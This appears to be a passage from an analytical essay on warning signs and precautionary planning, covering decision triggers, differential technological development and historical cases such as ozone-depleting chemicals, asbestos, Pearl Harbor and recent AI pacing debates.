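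#### Triggers for reassessment

Despite their objection, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. Two examples are AI systems showing they can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI is still far away.

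Even these triggers need more precise wording. Suppose "several weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours. At the current rate of growth, METR's highest time horizon will pass 80 hours in less than six months. The much shorter horizon suggested by OpenAI's records of real work would take about 18 months to reach 80 hours. Both estimates also assume that succeeding half the time is enough, which the trigger doesn't specify.

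The second trigger is similarly unclear. OpenAI's figure of 46% is close to half, but it is the success rate on fairly short research tasks, of two to four hours, not the share of all AI research that AI has automated. A usable trigger would specify the measure, the level, who decides whether AI has reached it, and how soon the reassessment must happen.

### Automatic responses, reviews and free judgement

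A review can prevent a planner from paying for a response to a false alarm, but it also delays the response when the danger is real. Let p, c and L be the probability, cost and harm from the action-threshold formula, with p now measured after the sign appears. Let e₁ be the fraction of the risk that an immediate response removes, and e₂ the fraction it removes after a review. If the review always reaches the right answer and costs nothing itself, it is better than an automatic response when

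(1 − p) × c > p × L × (e₁ − e₂)

The left side is the money saved by not responding to false alarms. The right side is the protection lost through delay.

Suppose a review delays the screening programme, so that it removes 25% of the risk instead of 30%. If the sign raises the risk to 50%, the review saves an average of 2 units but loses 2.5 units of protection, so the government should respond automatically. If a weaker sign raises the risk to only 20%, the review saves 3.2 units and loses 1, so the government should review first. Real reviews make mistakes, which is a reason to use them somewhat less often than this calculation suggests.

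Automatic responses suit strong signs that leave little time to act, especially when the response is cheap or easy to reverse. For example, the Thames Barrier's operators have little time to deliberate when a storm surge is coming, and they can reopen the gates afterwards. Automatic responses also help when the people who would otherwise decide have a reason to find no danger, as an AI developer does when it tests its own product. But they are easier to game. If a company knows that a score of 80% on a test will trigger costly safeguards, it has a reason to produce a model that scores 79%.

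Mandatory reviews make sense when a sign is hard to interpret, the response would be expensive or irreversible, and there is time for a review. Choosing a replacement for the Thames Barrier is such a decision, and so is changing national policy because AI has passed a milestone. Options can be prepared before the review. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a proposal by a group of prominent researchers for a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as particular AI capabilities or harms, to candidate policy responses. Officials would still choose among them.

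Free judgement is most useful for events that nobody anticipated, because planners can't attach a response to a sign they haven't imagined. It also helps against an opponent who would exploit a known rule. An enemy that knows which troop movement will set off a counterattack can stop just short of that movement or provoke the counterattack deliberately. But free judgement is a poor choice for a danger that planners have foreseen, because the people deciding can again talk themselves out of acting.

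A single sign can set off more than one of these responses. If a major manufacturer launched a machine without screening, the government could automatically bring in the cheap reporting requirement described earlier. An independent panel could then have 60 days to consider the full programme, which would go ahead unless the panel published its reasons for stopping it. Officials who preferred to do nothing would therefore have to persuade the panel. Ministers could still act sooner if something happened that nobody had planned for.

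## Choosing what to speed up and what to slow down

Screening protects people only if it is added to gene-synthesis machines before thousands of machines without it are in use. Even if both technologies will eventually arrive, the world is much safer when screening comes first. Differential technological development applies this reasoning to technology in general.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so someone will evade a ban unless the technology needs rare materials or large factories. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and possibly in what order. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and accelerating the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other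 technologies. For biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and diagnostic tests, while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom thought a development that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it first. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so they could use that exception to justify an arms race.

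Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a whole portfolio of technologies in *Differential technology development*. They suggest delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which builds on their paper, explains the three kinds. The table adds an example of each for gene synthesis.

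| Kind | How it reduces risk | Existing example | For gene synthesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Carbon capture at power stations | Screening built into the machines |
| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without modifying the dangerous technology | Seat belts and airbags | Vaccines that laboratories can develop quickly |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power instead of fossil fuels | Central laboratories that screen orders and deliver so fast that few buyers want a machine |

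Each kind of technology depends on different people. A safety technology requires cooperation from the people who make or use the dangerous one, and they may resent it. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. Potential victims can often adopt a defensive technology themselves, while a substitute must appeal to the dangerous technology's customers.

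### How the gap determines the risk

Suppose a danger arrives in year 10 and its defence in year 13, with a 3% chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The chance of getting through all three years safely is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, so the total risk is

1 − 0.97³ = 8.7%

Bringing the defence forward by a year leaves two unprotected years and a risk of 5.9%. Delaying the danger by a year has the same effect. If a research boom brings both forward by two years, there are still three unprotected years and the risk is still 8.7%, but the unprotected years start sooner.

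The result is different if everything speeds up by the same factor, because that also shrinks the gap.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Year 10 | Year 13 | 8.7% |
| Defence a year earlier | Year 10 | Year 12 | 5.9% |
| Danger a year later | Year 11 | Year 13 | 5.9% |
| Both two years earlier | Year 8 | Year 11 | 8.7% |
| Everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 6.5 | 4.5% |
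| Everything half as fast | Year 20 | Year 26 | 16.7% |

Slowing all technology down could therefore make the world more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of AI development. In the model, a rule that slows development to keep the risk at any moment below a ceiling can increase the total risk, because people live with the smaller danger for longer. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points. Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk depends on how the model defines the hazard and how safety research works, so the figure is more useful as a warning than as an estimate.

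*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers another argument for speed. In its model, large organisations use the latest technology for protection, while small ones, which may attack, are T years behind. If science increases everyone's capabilities by a fraction g each year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to

(1 + g)^T

If small organisations lag ten years behind large ones, growth of 2% a year puts the large ones 22% ahead, and 4% puts them 48% ahead. But if AI gave small organisations half of the capabilities they lacked, the 48% lead would shrink to 19%. The argument also depends on attackers being behind, which wouldn't be true of a government's biological weapons programme.

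The last two rows of the table assume that the risk is 3% per calendar year at any speed. If disasters instead depend on how many machines people use or how many experiments they run, a world moving twice as fast might have a 6% risk each year. The total risk over 18 months would then be about 8.9%, so the benefit of speed would disappear. Shortening the gap by moving only one of the two dates doesn't depend on this assumption in the same way, so it is a safer choice when nobody knows where the risk comes from.

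### When planners can change the order

According to Sandbrink and colleagues, speeding up some technologies and slowing down others requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to affect when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. An earlier version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology.

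According to Sandberg, risks are easier to anticipate when they come from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects. Before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be far more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to develop stealth bombers. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the order in which technologies are developed, which is easiest to change when people know least about the technologies.

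Sandberg surveyed past bans to see when people can slow a technology down. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority can make and enforce the decision. The widespread ban on cloning people seems to have held mainly because there is so little demand. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code.

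An imperfect ban may still be useful. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He adds that opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor just by making them expensive to develop. In the timing example, an imperfect ban that delays the danger by a year is as good as a defence that arrives a year sooner.

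Speeding up has a practical advantage, however, because it needs fewer people to agree. Suppose ten groups could each develop a dangerous technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse and points out that it works in reverse for protective technologies. This is because a defence needs just one sponsor, whereas a ban requires all ten groups to hold back. If ten funders each have only a 10% chance of recognising a defence's value and paying for it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

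Money doesn't speed up everything, though. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Smaller sums go further in a neglected field, where researchers learn the most from the first studies, or when a working technology already exists to improve. It also helps if the protective technology acts directly on the problem, so that people can tell whether it works. Sandberg considers unglamorous work a good sign.

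### Buterin's defence-first programme

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the idea into a political programme in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wanted faster progress in four areas:

- resilient physical infrastructure, such as local energy supplies and communications that keep working in a war
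- protection from disease, including better indoor air, early detection and rapid vaccine development
- computer security, where most people agree on who the attacker is
- tools for judging information, where they often don't agree

Buterin's argument is partly about freedom. People who can easily defend themselves have less need of a powerful authority to protect them, and he gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. He therefore prefers defences that don't concentrate power. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance, because it makes rules easier to enforce. Both men wanted protective technologies to come first, but only Buterin required that nobody gain control over everyone else.

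This condition rules out some defences that might work, and decentralised defences may not be able to stop every danger. Buterin later accepted that AI might also need to be slowed down. In January 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability wasn't enough, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

### What would make markets do this

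Nielsen is more interested in who would pay for protective technology. Markets are good at providing it when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never really recovered after three of the planes crashed in its first year, and its competitors quickly learned to build safer aircraft. But nobody has the same incentive when a harm falls on other people, takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or is spread thinly over many victims. Most of the dangers that protective technologies address are like this.

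Suppose each unscreened gene-synthesis machine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that costs $10 billion. Its expected harm is $10,000. Screening would cost $2,000 per machine, but a laboratory would save almost nothing by paying for it, because almost all of the victims would be people outside it. A tax of $10,000 on each unscreened machine would make screening the cheaper choice.

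Nielsen discusses safety taxes like this, and a venture capital fund for protective technologies that the taxes could help finance. He also mentions *dominant assurance contracts*, in which people pledge money toward a shared benefit and receive a bonus if the pledges fall short of the total needed. The bonus gives people a reason to pledge even if they doubt others will.

The tax is hard to set. If officials thought the chance of an outbreak was one in ten million, they would set it at $1,000, and manufacturers would pay it rather than include screening. Nielsen doesn't claim to have solved this. He asks how a society could reward protection as strongly as markets reward things people want to buy. Governments have done this in a few cases with subsidies, guaranteed prices or bans that create a market for the replacement.

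### What happened in practice

#### Solar power

Governments spent decades supporting solar power as a substitute for fossil fuels before it could compete on price. From 2000, for example, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels an above-market price for their electricity for 20 years. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, the pattern that the price of solar modules falls by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles. Three doublings roughly halve the price, and 20 doublings cut it by about 99%. In 2019 dollars, modules cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019.

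If production causes the fall in solar panel prices, a subsidy that pays for some panels also makes them cheaper for every later buyer, including those in countries that never subsidised them. This makes subsidies an excellent way to speed up solar power, because they require neither a ban nor a rival's agreement.

But the pattern doesn't prove that production causes the fall in price. Cheaper panels also increase sales, and research might have made panels cheaper anyway. If shipments double every two years, a fall of 20% per doubling looks the same as a fall of about 11% a year that would have happened regardless. Sandberg lists several ways in which production can reduce costs, such as workers gaining experience and manufacturers standardising their designs, so the support probably brought cheap solar power forward, though it's much harder to say by how many years. Solar power also came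 late relative to the danger, and global emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2024.

#### Substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals

Early refrigerators used ammonia and other toxic gases. Manufacturers replaced these with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which aren't poisonous, and Nielsen sees this as the market reducing a risk customers cared about. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. This harm would be spread across many people rather than falling only on the buyer of a refrigerator, so market incentives to address it were weak.

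Governments responded with the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It first required countries to cut CFC production and consumption by about half, and later amendments required a phase-out. The restrictions gave chemical companies a guaranteed market for substitutes, and the substitutes made stricter limits easier to accept. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls, and researchers judge the treaty's effect by comparing the real ozone layer with simulations of a world without it.

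Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was imperfect, as Bostrom would have expected. Scientists reported in 2018 that annual emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could survive this because the damage depends on the amount released. Bostrom gave ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where imperfect regulation may be enough, unlike a self-replicating machine, where one breach could be fatal.

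The substitutes also needed replacing. Hydrofluorocarbons don't destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use by more than 80% over about 30 years. This was the second time a substitute had solved the problem it was meant for and contributed to another. Rejecting the substitutes for that reason would still have been a mistake, but planners should keep monitoring a protective technology after people adopt it.

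#### Giving defenders Claude Mythos first

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so those organisations had a head start of about two months.

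Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those may have been trivial, or repaired without anyone updating the ledger, but the backlog is still very large.

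Anthropic did much better with its own software, finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The two counts may include very different kinds of flaw, so they aren't directly comparable. But Anthropic controls its own code and can assign engineers to repair it, while many maintainers of widely used software are volunteers with little time.

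In the timing example, users are protected only once they have installed a repair. Early access to Mythos sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the later steps. More money for maintainers, or AI that writes repairs they can trust, might therefore shorten the gap more than a longer head start would.

### Delaying one training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the initial stage, when a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few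 months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Lifland estimates that only about 6% of the delay affects the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, because research and development continue. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* confirms that smaller-scale research is going ahead during the delay, so much of the work that would make later models dangerous carries on as before. Researchers can still test new methods and prepare better data, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November.

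Lifland's estimates for another measure are much higher. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. If the company kept doing this as AI took over more of its own development, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. A waiting period probably causes a longer delay because it applies to every new model, and each model helps to build the next.

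The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Governments could enforce it by requiring companies to use their computers to run existing models rather than develop new ones. The pause would stop the research that continues during Anthropic's delay.

With the 3% annual risk from the timing example, postponing the danger by two and a half days would reduce the total risk by only about 0.02 percentage points, while bringing the defence forward by a year would reduce it by 2.8 points. The work Anthropic does during the delay may therefore matter more than the delay itself. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Lifland's estimate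 doesn't measure how much sooner that work will provide protection.

Outsiders also can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

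### Objections and replies

#### Rivals will fill the gap

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on the grounds that less careful rivals would set the pace. The same reasoning counts against any company or country slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure against doing so. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development everywhere at once.

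Slowing down may not help rivals catch up, because they often depend on the leader. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and avoid expensive mistakes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might not change much.

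This reply works better for some delays than for others. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power to use up part of their lead, though probably not all. The reply is also weaker for American companies only a few months apart, since a competitor that has nearly caught up can continue without a leader to follow. And a lead of several months allows a delay no longer than that. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China necessary.

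The objection doesn't apply to protective technologies. If rivals rush to copy a better vaccine or a way to make software more secure, everyone is safer. A planner who can't stop competitors from racing can still try to steer them toward safer technologies.

#### The same technology attacks and defends

Many technologies are both dangerous and protective. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States from nuclear missiles. Nielsen points out that many analysts feared it would make nuclear war more likely. A country that can block retaliation has less to deter it from attacking first, and its enemy might do something desperate before the shield is ready. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who could vaccinate their own side before releasing the disease.

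When a technology could help or harm, planners can often reduce the risk by choosing who receives it first and in what form. Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws for attackers as easily as for defenders, so the company gave defenders early access. Nielsen makes a similar point about brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with advanced AI or let companies and governments influence their thoughts. Much depends on who owns the devices, how secure they are, and whether there are open-source versions. A planner could fund secure devices that their users control, instead of asking whether to speed up brain-computer interfaces as a whole.

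This won't always work, because early access helps defenders only if they can act on it before attackers catch up, and other engineers can modify any published design.

#### A cure may need the danger first

Researchers may be unable to build a defence against something that doesn't exist yet. For this reason, AI companies often argue that they need more capable systems to learn how to make such systems safe. Nielsen agrees that this is true of making one particular system safe. But he thinks this approach also destabilises the world, because it leads to more capable systems that other people may not bother to make safe.

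Some defenses can be developed before the threat exists. Quantum computers will be able to break most of today's encryption once they are powerful enough, and cryptographers have already designed replacements because they knew what kinds of calculation a quantum computer would be good at. The replacements have to be in use well before such a machine exists, since a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. A secret that has to last 15 years needs the new encryption at least 15 years before the first powerful quantum computer.

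When researchers do need the dangerous technology, they can keep it on a small scale while they work on the cure. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses how fast a society should expand the use of a technology that might be harmful. Expanding use slowly gives people time to learn whether it is harmful and to develop protection. The analysis includes harms that are harder to reduce once a technology is widely used, which makes the early, small-scale period especially valuable.

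Sometimes a technology proposed as a defense against other dangers is itself one of the greatest dangers. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI probably the most dangerous of these technologies, so it suggests that delaying AI by another year could reduce the total risk even if the others arrive on time. But it doesn't recommend delaying AI for centuries, because the other technologies would then arrive without AI to help manage them.

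#### Nobody can tell which technologies are protective

Nielsen has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive. He worries that funders could create more problems than they solve by backing technologies they have mislabeled. One of his own examples of a clearly protective technology, fire-retardant building material, is a poor choice because the category includes asbestos, which causes cancer.

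Sandberg replies that we can still make some judgements, even if they are unreliable. It was fairly obvious that solar power would do more good than harm, and it would be just as obvious that a new poison lasting for centuries would do more harm than good. He also thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good overall. For example, people can support better brakes whether they love or hate cars.

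A planner can allow for mistakes by asking how much harm a technology would do if their judgement were wrong. Suppose a new technology would reduce the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points if it is protective and increase it by 3 points if it isn't. Ignoring the cost, speeding it up is worthwhile if the planner is more than 50% sure it is protective. If a mistake would instead increase the risk by 12 points, the planner needs to be more than 80% sure. Better air filters are therefore a good investment even for someone with little confidence in their foresight, while a new method for modifying viruses requires much more certainty.

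Nielsen recommends that independent people with different views reassess these judgements regularly. He also points out that the approach assumes more technology will fix the problems technology causes, which gives more power to the people who build it. Those people have an interest in calling their work protective, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide.

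## How warnings fail and how to judge the result

An unwanted future can arrive even when a planner is watching for it. People may see no warning sign, see one but not believe it, believe it but do nothing, or act and make things worse. Each failure leaves different evidence and needs a different remedy.

| Failure | What an investigator finds later | What might have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody saw a sign | No report from the time, though unread data may contain the sign | Better monitoring, or different signs |
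| People saw it but didn't believe it | Reports of the sign, and an estimate of the danger that hardly moved | A likelihood ratio agreed beforehand, or a quick check |
| People believed it but didn't act | A high estimate of the danger, and budgets and rules that stayed the same | A trigger, money, and someone with the authority to act |
| The action made things worse | More harm where people acted than where they didn't | A small trial, or a response that is easy to reverse |

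In practice the failures overlap. In the early 1980s a NASA satellite was recording very low ozone over Antarctica, but the software flagged the lowest readings as probable errors. The scientists checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, whose readings were wrong. They were still working on the problem in 1985, when British researchers with instruments on the ground announced the ozone hole. Disbelief and inaction can also be hard to tell apart, since an official who doesn't want to pay for a response has a reason to remain unconvinced.

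The best-known collection of such failures is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Experts on 14 hazards dated the first warning of each, described what people did with it, and estimated the costs. The first credible warnings came in 1896 for radiation, 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. *Late lessons* concludes in its preface that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The agency accepts, however, that nobody could have foreseen some of the harms.

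A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol, mercury and DDT. The editors and their advisers chose the topics, and nearly all of the historical cases are misses. They can show how people ignore a good warning, but not how often a warning turns out to be good. That would require a list of all the warnings given in 1898, including those about harms that never happened.

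### A century of warnings about asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had looked at the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the 2001 volume, reports that policymakers received her report and two similar ones and ignored them.

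A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease. The man said that nine people he had worked with in one room had died at about thirty. Murray reported this to a government inquiry in 1906. He added that he had only the man's word for it and that factories were now said to be controlling the dust, but nobody checked either claim.

Suppose each of the nine had a 30% chance of dying from other causes during the 14 years this man worked there, which is a high estimate for people so young. The chance that all nine would die is 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. The man might have been exaggerating, or tuberculosis might have spread through the room, but an inspector could have resolved much of this doubt by visiting the factory.

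The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. The Factory Department investigated twice more by 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

Disbelief ended in 1930, when two government inspectors published a study of 363 workers. Among those employed for 20 years or more, 66% had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, compared with none of those employed for less than four years. The true rate was probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust.

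From then on, the main failure was inaction. The authorities prosecuted only two cases under the rules between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although people who installed and used asbestos could be at greater risk. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published this despite the company's attempts to stop him. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer that a few months of exposure could cause. New British rules in 1969 still took no account of cancer. The government tightened them after a 1982 television documentary about a dying woman who had worked with asbestos for a few months. It banned all asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report.

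The delay was partly because the diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, while factories were gradually becoming less dusty. Sick workers had always been exposed to earlier, dustier conditions, so at any date someone could say that current conditions were safe, and nobody could prove otherwise for decades. Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party, which left out the people who had died.

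Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The true figure may be lower, because the estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace and substitutes for some uses weren't available until the 1970s. Other countries took longer, including the United States, which announced a ban on continuing uses only in March 2024, according to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S*.

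### How many alarms were false

The 2001 volume included no false alarms. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received none they considered suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched publications and websites for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles. They reported the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and Hansen and Tickner retold them for the second volume in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

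To count as genuine, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have regulated the suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned
- American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
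- the long American reluctance to approve irradiated food

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, but their count can't support that. Their 88 cases are alleged false alarms, mostly from writers who thought governments regulated too much, so the study shows that such allegations are often wrong. To find how often precautionary rules are mistaken, researchers would have to start from a list of the rules.

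The result also depends on how Hansen and Tickner classified the doubtful cases. They classed 28 of the 88 cases as real risks and 32 as undecided because the evidence wasn't settled. Leaving out the undecided cases, 4 of 32 alarms were false, or 12.5%. If every undecided case proved harmless and governments had regulated them all, the figure would be 36 of 64, or 56%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the "real" category includes risks nobody has demonstrated, for example because the researchers treated a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. He has a point, since one of their real risks is the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators consider generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others can try.

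Requiring a government rule also excludes some harmful scares. Vaccination rates in Britain fell after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. But no government restricted the vaccine, so that case doesn't count as a false alarm.

A low rate of false alarms isn't necessarily a good sign. If the threshold for acting is as low as the screening programme's, most alarms should be false, so a government whose alarms are nearly all real is probably waiting too long.

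### Why Pearl Harbor looks obvious now

Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the United States could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages and usually knew what its diplomats would do next. In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) argued that the country was unprepared despite so many warnings because the relevant signals were buried in "noise", a mass of information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere.

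In September 1941, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers had read the message by October. It now looks like a request for a target map, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and Seattle, and some officers in Washington thought it was just trying to shorten its agents' reports. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell, but the officer they telephoned was expecting American bombers from California.

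Warning signs are easier to recognize once the outcome is known. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 reports, of which ten concern a real plan to attack Hawaii. The analyst marks 80% of the relevant reports as alarming, but also 5% of the others. That produces eight correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so an alarming report has only a 14% chance of concerning the real plan. A historian who already knows the target can pick out the eight correct alarms and may not understand how anyone missed them.

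Expectations made the sorting worse. Washington's war warning of 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets. The Army commander in Hawaii mainly feared sabotage, so he had his planes parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed a "poverty of expectations", a habit of concentrating on a few familiar dangers.

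The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter. He argued that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, so the Americans needed more intelligence and not just better analysis. If he was right, the case is closer to "nobody saw a sign". But one important sign required no further codebreaking. American listeners had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers because the carriers had stopped using their radios. Naval intelligence assumed the carriers were in home waters, where they had been during earlier silences. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) modeled an analyst who must repeatedly choose between issuing a warning and waiting for more information. They applied the model to the weeks before the attack and found that the silence carried considerable information.

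A weak sign can justify a modest response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on Hawaii was 1%, and that a long silence was three times as likely if an attack was coming. The silence would raise the chance to only about 3%. If extra air patrols used resources worth 1 unit and would prevent half of a 100-unit loss, their action threshold would be 2%, so the silence would justify them. But other bases faced similar risks, and Hawaii had too few long-range planes to search in every direction for weeks.

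Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to criticise military plans that rely on an unmistakable warning. Such a plan sets the threshold for action close to 100% certainty, and an enemy who wants surprise will try to keep the evidence below that.

### The warnings before Covid-19

The general danger of a pandemic was well known before Covid-19. The British government had ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks to the country for more than a decade. In 2016 it rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans wouldn't cope with a severe one. In 2019 American officials ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. It exposed shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. That September an international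 panel, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

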